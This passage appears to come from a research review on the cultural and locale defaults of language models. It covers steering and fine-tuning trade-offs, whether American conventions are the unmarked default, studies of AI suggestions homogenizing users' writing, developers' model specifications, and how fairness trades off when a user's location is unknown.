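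| English steering | Adds a vector that moves activations towards English | +0.3 |

On average, all four methods lowered accuracy on local questions. Cross-lingual optimization lowered it the most, by 3.4 points, and multilingual instruction tuning the least. After training, the models also chose the US or British answer more often when it was among the options. This fits LocQA's finding that instruction-tuned models include American answers in more of their replies.

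The proposed remedy, *Surgical Steering*, adds two vectors while the model runs. One moves activations towards English at layer 20 of 48, where general knowledge benefits most, and the other moves them towards local answers at layer 28. Together they improved both scores compared with the same models without steering, and the models chose US and British answers less often. But all the trained models still favoured those answers more than the original model did.

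A fact that one steering method fails to recover may still be in the model, so Han, Agrawal and Briakou go beyond their evidence when they conclude that some cultural knowledge is irretrievably lost. They also tested their remedy narrowly, making the local vector from 100 BLEnD questions and measuring localization on other BLEnD questions. The trade-off is better supported, because the average loss appeared with all four methods. A developer who improves a model's Korean by training it on translated English answers should therefore check afterwards which emergency number it gives in Korean.

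### A locale field and a library

For many conventions, a product can avoid training by passing the user's locale to the model and letting ordinary software do the formatting or conversion. In the SPAN test of calendars, for example, a conversion function raised GPT-4o's score to 95 per cent.

Mukherjee and colleagues measured how much training with location labels helps when a model also receives the locale with each question. They trained pairs of models from scratch on 41.9 billion tokens of news. One model in each pair was trained on articles labelled with their web address, country and continent, and the other on the articles alone. With 3 billion parameters, the labelled model's preference between two countries' answers moved in the right direction in 24.1 per cent of pairs, against 21.4 per cent for the unlabelled model. With 1 billion parameters, the figures were 7.8 and 6.0 per cent,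 so the larger size helped much more than the labels did.

Keeping the labels takes almost no effort, since the web address alone gave most of the benefit when the models predicted news text. But models trained without any text from a continent did worse on that continent's news, even with labels. The study used small models, so it doesn't show how well a leading assistant would use a locale field.

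The table shows how far software can go once it has the right locale.

| Convention | What can settle it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Date order, first weekday, clock | A formatting library | How to read a date that the user typed, such as 03/04/2026 |
| Units and currency | A library and current exchange rates | Mixed habits, as in Britain |
| Other calendars | A conversion function | Festivals that depend on a local moon sighting |
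| Emergency numbers, public holidays, tax deadlines | An official table that someone keeps up to date | Which country a traveller means |
| Gifts, tipping, politeness | At most, a guide to customs | Whether the custom applies to these people |
| Names and settings in a story | Name registers, in part | What the user would find natural |

For the first four rows, a developer has little reason to train a model to remember what software can look up, especially when the facts change. The model still has to call the tool and use the result. Training could usefully target that skill, which is narrower than knowing every country's conventions.

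Web search helps less with social norms. Guo and colleagues found that native Chinese speakers could answer 96 per cent of CARE's questions about Chinese social norms without looking anything up. The best of the top ten Google results for each question scored 2.69 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.72 for GPT-4o. Web pages seldom answer a question directly, which lowers their score, but people may also seldom write down customs that everyone around them knows. *MSQA* (2026), a test built from local sources in several languages, also found that general web search did not consistently fill gaps in cultural knowledge.

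### What has been shown to generalize

Several kinds of training have improved results on tests that the researchers didn't build themselves. After tuning on CARE, most models also did better on BLEnD and on Include, a set of multiple-choice questions in local languages, though not on Include's Arabic part. CRISP also improved results on CultureForest, but the team tested only cultures that were in the training data.

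There is less evidence for countries left out of training. *Zhyper* (2025) describes a system that adjusts a model's weights according to a written description of a culture. On average, it beat prompting and other kinds of fine-tuning for countries and regions left out of training, but not for Oceania. Because it needs the description, it still depends on knowing where the user is. The CultureLens training against false norms also carried over to new countries. *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge* (2025) found that cultural training improved answers to questions about images in languages missing from that training data, without a loss of general skills.

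No experiment described here shows that training a model on one kind of convention improves its handling of another. The researchers either trained on customs and tested customs, or trained on Japanese text and tested knowledge of Japan. None of them used LocQA or CAPRI to test whether the trained model would choose the right emergency number or unit unprompted. The evidence so far supports training as a way to improve a model's answers about particular cultures, but not as a general fix for wrong defaults.

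Researchers could test this directly with fairly few resources. They could run LocQA and CAPRI on the public CARE and CRISP models and on the original models, then repeat the questions with different wording and late in a long conversation. If the CARE and CRISP models scored higher than the originals even on countries and conventions missing from the training data, that would be the first good evidence of a general skill at following local conventions.

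## Whose point of view a default expresses

British postage stamps don't name the country that issues them. Britain produced the first ones in 1840, when there were no foreign stamps to confuse them with, and every other country now prints its name on its stamps. Similarly, American government agencies use .gov in their web addresses, while British agencies use .gov.uk. Linguists call the form that needs no label *unmarked* and the labelled form *marked*, as with "nurse" and "male nurse".

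A model's defaults can divide its users in the same way. If a model assumes the United States, an American can ask when the tax year ends and get a useful answer, while a Kenyan has to add "in Kenya". Critics conclude that such a default expresses an American point of view. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A single answer to a locale-ambiguous question has to follow some place's convention.
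2. People who share that convention get the right answer without saying where they live.
3. Everyone else has to notice the mismatch and supply the missing context.
4. The reply therefore treats one group's situation as normal, often without mentioning it.

In her 1988 essay *Situated Knowledges*, the historian of science Donna Haraway argued that all knowledge comes from some position, and that people in unmarked positions, such as white men, can present their own view as a view from nowhere, which she called the "god trick". She didn't think all views were equally good, but she thought people become more objective by admitting where they stand. Beginning a chatbot's reply with "In the United States" makes explicit a position that would otherwise go unstated.

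Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star argued in *Sorting Things Out* (1999) that every standard favours some points of view over others. They considered this unavoidable and not bad in itself, but wanted people to recognise it as an ethical choice. The classification systems they discussed range from causes of death to race under apartheid.

The four steps concern who has to do extra work, so they apply even if a model has no opinions. That work can fall unevenly even when the cause is innocent, as with the stamps. Critics often also claim that a default exists because developers, or the people who wrote the training text, treat American life as normal, but this stronger claim about causes needs its own evidence.

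Psychologists at the University of Southern California recently made a version of the stronger claim. According to USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing*, they argue in an opinion piece that models often align with "WHELM" perspectives: Western, high-income, educated, liberal and male. These five traits need separate tests. A chair priced in dollars may be evidence of an American default, but it doesn't show whether the model leans liberal or male.

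### Other explanations for a default

A default may repeat whatever is most common in the training text. If so, it should match the most common choice in text of the same language, and it should change when a developer changes the mix of training text. American spelling fits this explanation well, but the name Elara, which models often give to heroines, doesn't. Even a perfect match wouldn't show that a default treats users alike, because what is common in the text depends on who had internet access, who wrote in English and which pages developers collected.

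The model may instead follow a worldwide standard. This is detectable only where American practice differs from the standard, as it does for units of measurement but not for the Gregorian calendar. When a model uses metric units without any cues, Americans have to ask for the units they normally use.

The strongest defence of a default is that the model is making a sensible guess about the likeliest user. If so, the default should change with the language and the product, and the model should drop it as soon as the user mentions a place and add a warning when a mistake would be serious. Models do favour countries with more speakers of the language, as they would if they were guessing this way. But this doesn't explain why Mor-Lan and colleagues found American answers in Korean, or why the models in the CAPRI test could identify a French user and still choose the wrong unit.

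Counting how often a model names the country whose rules it gives would test the critics' argument more directly. If, for example, it named the country in 30 per cent of the replies that gave American rules and in 90 per cent of those that gave another country's, American rules would be the unmarked ones, whatever the cause. Researchers could run this test on the replies from Wang and Suresh's audit by labelling each one according to whether it names the country.

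### Metaphors with no culture named

In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) tested whether a model's answer to a prompt that names no culture is closer to its American answer than to its answers for other countries. They asked Gemini 3 Flash to complete sentences such as "Time is like ..." for time, death, success, family and freedom. The prompt asked for a metaphor associated with the United States, Japan, China, India or Brazil, or named no culture. The model answered each version 20 times, always in English, giving 600 metaphors.

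The researchers converted each metaphor into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and averaged the 20 lists for each version. They then compared distances between the averages. For a country c, the calculation amounts to

US lead = distance(default, c) − distance(default, US)

If the default answers are 0.10 from the American ones and 0.16 from the Indian ones, the US lead over India is 0.06. A negative result means that the default is closer to the other country. These are the differences that were statistically significant:

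| Concept | Default closer to the US than to | Default closer to another country than to the US |
|---|---|---|
| Time | India, Brazil | |
| Death | China, India, Brazil | |
| Success | | Japan |
| Family | | |
| Freedom | India | Brazil |

Six of the 20 comparisons favour the United States, two favour another country and 12 show no clear difference. Only the findings for time and death are solid. The results for success and freedom pass only the weakest threshold for significance, which one or two of 20 comparisons would probably pass by chance.

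The finding about death has another possible explanation. When the prompt named India, 17 of the 20 metaphors described a clay pot that shatters, so that the air inside rejoins the sky. For China, most described a fallen leaf returning to its roots. Such distinctive images would be far from almost any general metaphor about death. The default answers may therefore be closer to the American ones because both are less specific, rather than because the default is American.

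Critics could reply that this is what being unmarked means, since the model adds obvious local detail for India and China but much less for the United States. The distances can't settle this, and they don't support the paper's term "Western defaultism" either, because the test included no other Western country and the default was never significantly closer to the United States than to Japan. Adding France and Nigeria would help, as would asking people to guess which country the default metaphors came from.

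### GPT and ERNIE in English and Chinese

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, compared OpenAI's GPT with ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, and found that the language of the prompt shifted both models' responses in the same direction. This suggests that a default does not express the outlook of a model's makers. If it did, the American and Chinese models should differ whatever language people used.

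MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025) describes a study that gave two models tests from cultural psychology in Chinese and English. Some of the tests measure whether a person puts their own goals or the group's first, for instance by asking for a rating of "I respect decisions made by my group". Others measure whether a person explains behaviour by personality or by circumstances. Each model gave 100 responses per measure in each language. Both models put more weight on the group and on context when answering in Chinese, as Chinese people tend to do in such tests, and answered more like Americans in English.

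The difference also affected practical advice. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds* describes a test in which GPT helped an insurance company choose a slogan. In English it favoured "Your future, your peace of mind", and in Chinese it favoured a slogan about "your family's future". When told in English to play a Chinese person, GPT gave answers closer to its Chinese ones. The researchers worry that people in Singapore and Malaysia may absorb American individualism by using AI in English, but they didn't test any users.

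Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the pattern. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, ran similar tests on eight newer models, including GPT-4.1 and ERNIE 4.5, with 30 to 60 items in each main experiment. They found some scattered effects of language, such as in how GPT, ERNIE and Qwen explained behaviour, but no consistent effect.

Their study isn't an exact replication, because the original team hadn't released its test items, and some of the changes would tend to hide an effect. They had the models give their most likely answer every time, whereas 100 varied responses can reveal a slight leaning. They also made the models justify each answer. In the experiment on explanations of behaviour, they told the models, in both English and Chinese, to respond as an average Chinese person. Lu and colleagues had found that such an instruction makes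 the English answers resemble the Chinese ones.

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, compared GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 on eight tasks, some involving pictures. Image generators from the same companies did any drawing the tasks required. The tasks gave 18 measures on which researchers have compared East Asians with North Americans. The table shows how often the differences between the models matched those between the two groups of people.

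| Comparison | Matched the human pattern | Contradicted it | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Chinese and English prompts | 8 | 7 | 3 |

Neither the maker's country nor the language predicted the results much better than chance. Language did have the expected effect on explanations of behaviour, the task most like those of Lu and colleagues. Their finding may therefore hold for some questionnaires without showing that a model has one outlook in English and another in Chinese. The evidence is firmer for practical questions, where Wang and Suresh found that language strongly affected which country's rules a model applied.

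### What happens to people's writing

A default matters more if it changes what people write. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and a request to a boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote unaided. The rest saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed, and could accept one by pressing Tab.

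GPT-4o's first food suggestion to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival suggestion was always Christmas. It switched to Indian suggestions once the text included Indian context, but participants had to type that context themselves.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of Indian and American texts | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy of a program that guesses the writer's country | 90.6% | 83.5% |
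| The same, for the leave requests only | 82.9% | 60.0% |
| Indians who chose an Indian public figure | 54% | 44% |
| Indians who chose Christmas | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Indians who chose sushi | 0 of 24 | 3 of 36 |

The result for leave requests is striking because always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55 per cent of the AI-assisted writers. It also shows that the change went beyond the choice of food or festival. Indians who wrote about Diwali with AI tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings, while those who wrote unaided described worship in more detail.

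Some convergence was bound to happen, though, because GPT-4o supplied about 53 per cent of the Indians' text and 42 per cent of the Americans'. Two groups that take about half their words from one source will sound more alike even if the source favours neither. To find the direction of the convergence, the researchers compared assisted writers from each country with unassisted writers from the other. With assistance, the Indians' writing became more like unassisted American writing (effect size 0.22), and the Americans' became more like unassisted Indian writing (0.12). Both effects are small, and they look more certain than they are because the tests treat thousands of pairs of texts as separate observations although only 118 people took part.

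The changes in what people chose to write about are even weaker evidence. If AI had no influence, there would still be about a one in five chance that all three sushi essays fell in the larger group. The number of Indian participants who chose Christmas hardly changed.

Similarity scores can also mislead because they may rise or fall merely when texts get longer or shorter, as Liu and Shu (2026) show in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*. This probably doesn't undermine the Indian experiment, since all four groups wrote texts of similar length. Liu and Shu also reviewed 31 studies and judged that none of the one-off comparisons using this type of commercial measuring tool were at risk of this error.

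No direct replication has appeared, but *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) tested a related question with 86 Japanese and 89 American employees. Each wrote three difficult emails to a boss in their own language: one alone, one with a direct AI draft and one with an indirect, apologetic AI draft. The researchers counted apologies, polite requests and similar markers per 100 words. Without AI, the Japanese emails contained more of these markers than the American ones. The table shows how the drafts changed the counts.

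| Writers | With the direct draft | With the indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American | −0.53 | +4.90 |

The drafts therefore influenced style in both directions, and each group's writing changed most when the draft clashed with its usual style. This is partly because, on average, 87 to 95 per cent of the words in the final emails came from the draft. The emails took on the draft's style, which was only a small change for writers whose own style was already similar.

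The study also leaves out people who declined a draft. Only 64 per cent of the Americans asked for one both times, compared with 97 per cent of the Japanese, and some of those who declined said they wanted to sound like themselves. The researchers deliberately picked drafts that differed sharply in style, so the experiment shows how a mismatched draft affects an email but doesn't measure how often models produce one. In all three models used for the drafts, Japanese prompts produced a more indirect style than English ones, so someone who asks for an email in Japanese may get a fairly suitable draft by default.

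Neither experiment checked whether participants wrote differently afterwards without AI. The University of Southern California team fears a loop in which people publish AI-influenced text, developers train new models on it, and variety shrinks further. That could happen, but Liu and Shu have found little sign of it so far in their data. Posts on a conservative Reddit forum and on technical question-and-answer sites seemed to become more similar after ChatGPT's release, but this apparent rise in similarity disappeared once Liu and Shu allowed for text length. Those sites were in English, so the result is weak evidence about Indian or Japanese writing.

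### What developers say they want

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how their models should behave, and both treat defaults as adjustable by users and businesses. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) defines default behaviours as what the model does without specific instructions, and states that they should be the best behaviours for the context. One example is replying in the user's language, which is a sound rule, but a user's language does not reliably indicate their location.

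Anthropic also wants its model to give balanced perspectives on controversial topics. The company warns that because the model talks to so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same, and it mentions "a homogenization of views" as a danger. The passage is about opinions, but the same reasoning applies to the model's default email styles and festivals.

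OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) lists "choosing sensible defaults" among its principles and acknowledges that they won't suit every user. Contextual cues, background knowledge or the user's history can override its most flexible rules, called guidelines. By that logic, a French phone number should be enough to switch a reply to Celsius. In OpenAI's own consumer products, however, localization may not override any rule above the level of a guideline, except to comply with the law. The company says its released models don't yet fully follow the document.

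An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from February 2025, included a rule called "Assume an objective point of view". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists it among the rules that users can override. Haraway would presumably object to the name. A model can at least describe several positions on a contested political question, and some conventions have a neutral form, such as a date with the month written out. But Germany and Austria have different dialling codes, so a model that gives only one code has to favour one country.

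OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives human autonomy and intellectual freedom as reasons for wanting models to follow instructions instead of their own judgement of what benefits humanity. These reasons support letting users choose their own conventions. They don't fully answer the critics, because users who have to ask for their conventions are still doing work that an American may not have to do.

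### Can a default be fair to everyone?

Fairness could mean treating countries equally, weighting them by population, or giving each user the best chance of a suitable answer. These aims conflict when a model doesn't know where the user is. Suppose someone asks in German for "the international dialling code". The answer is +49 for Germany, +43 for Austria and +41 for Switzerland, and about 85, 9 and 6 per cent of the three countries' German speakers live in each. If p is a country's share of the users and q is how often the model gives that country's code, then

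share of users who get the right code = Σ p × q

| Aim | What the model does | Germans right | Austrians right | Swiss right | All users right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of countries | Gives each code a third of the time | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Weighting by population | Gives each code in proportion to its country's share | 85% | 9% | 6% | 73% |
| Best fit to the unknown user | Always gives +49 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 85% |

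A single code can satisfy all three aims only if the countries have equally many users or share the same answer, as with the emergency number 112, which works in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Otherwise, equal treatment gives more users the wrong answer than the best guess does. Taken literally, it would also give Liechtenstein, with about 40,000 people, the same weight as Germany. Population weighting has little to recommend it here, since it also serves fewer users than the best guess and still gives most Austrians and Swiss the wrong answer.

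The conflict disappears if the model has a reliable location for each user. Every user then gets the right code, each country's users do equally well, and the codes appear in proportion to the number of people asking from each country. But if the model recognises German cues more reliably than Swiss ones, equal treatment fails again.

A short list also works. Anthropic's constitution recommends imagining that 1,000 different users have sent the same message, and choosing the reply as a policy for all of them. The constitution introduces this exercise for requests that might be harmful, but the exercise suits this question too. If 1,000 German speakers asked, a reply giving only +49 would be wrong for about 150 of them, while a list of all three codes with their countries would work for everyone. The model would still have to choose an order, but order matters little in a list of three.

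Stories are harder, because a user's location doesn't show what the user wants to read. Someone in Zurich may not want a heroine from Zurich. If a model always set its stories where its users live, countries with few users would rarely appear in them. But a request for "a story" has no wrong setting, so a developer could vary the settings widely across users, and set more stories in small countries, without making any reply worse. Users who care about the setting could still specify one.
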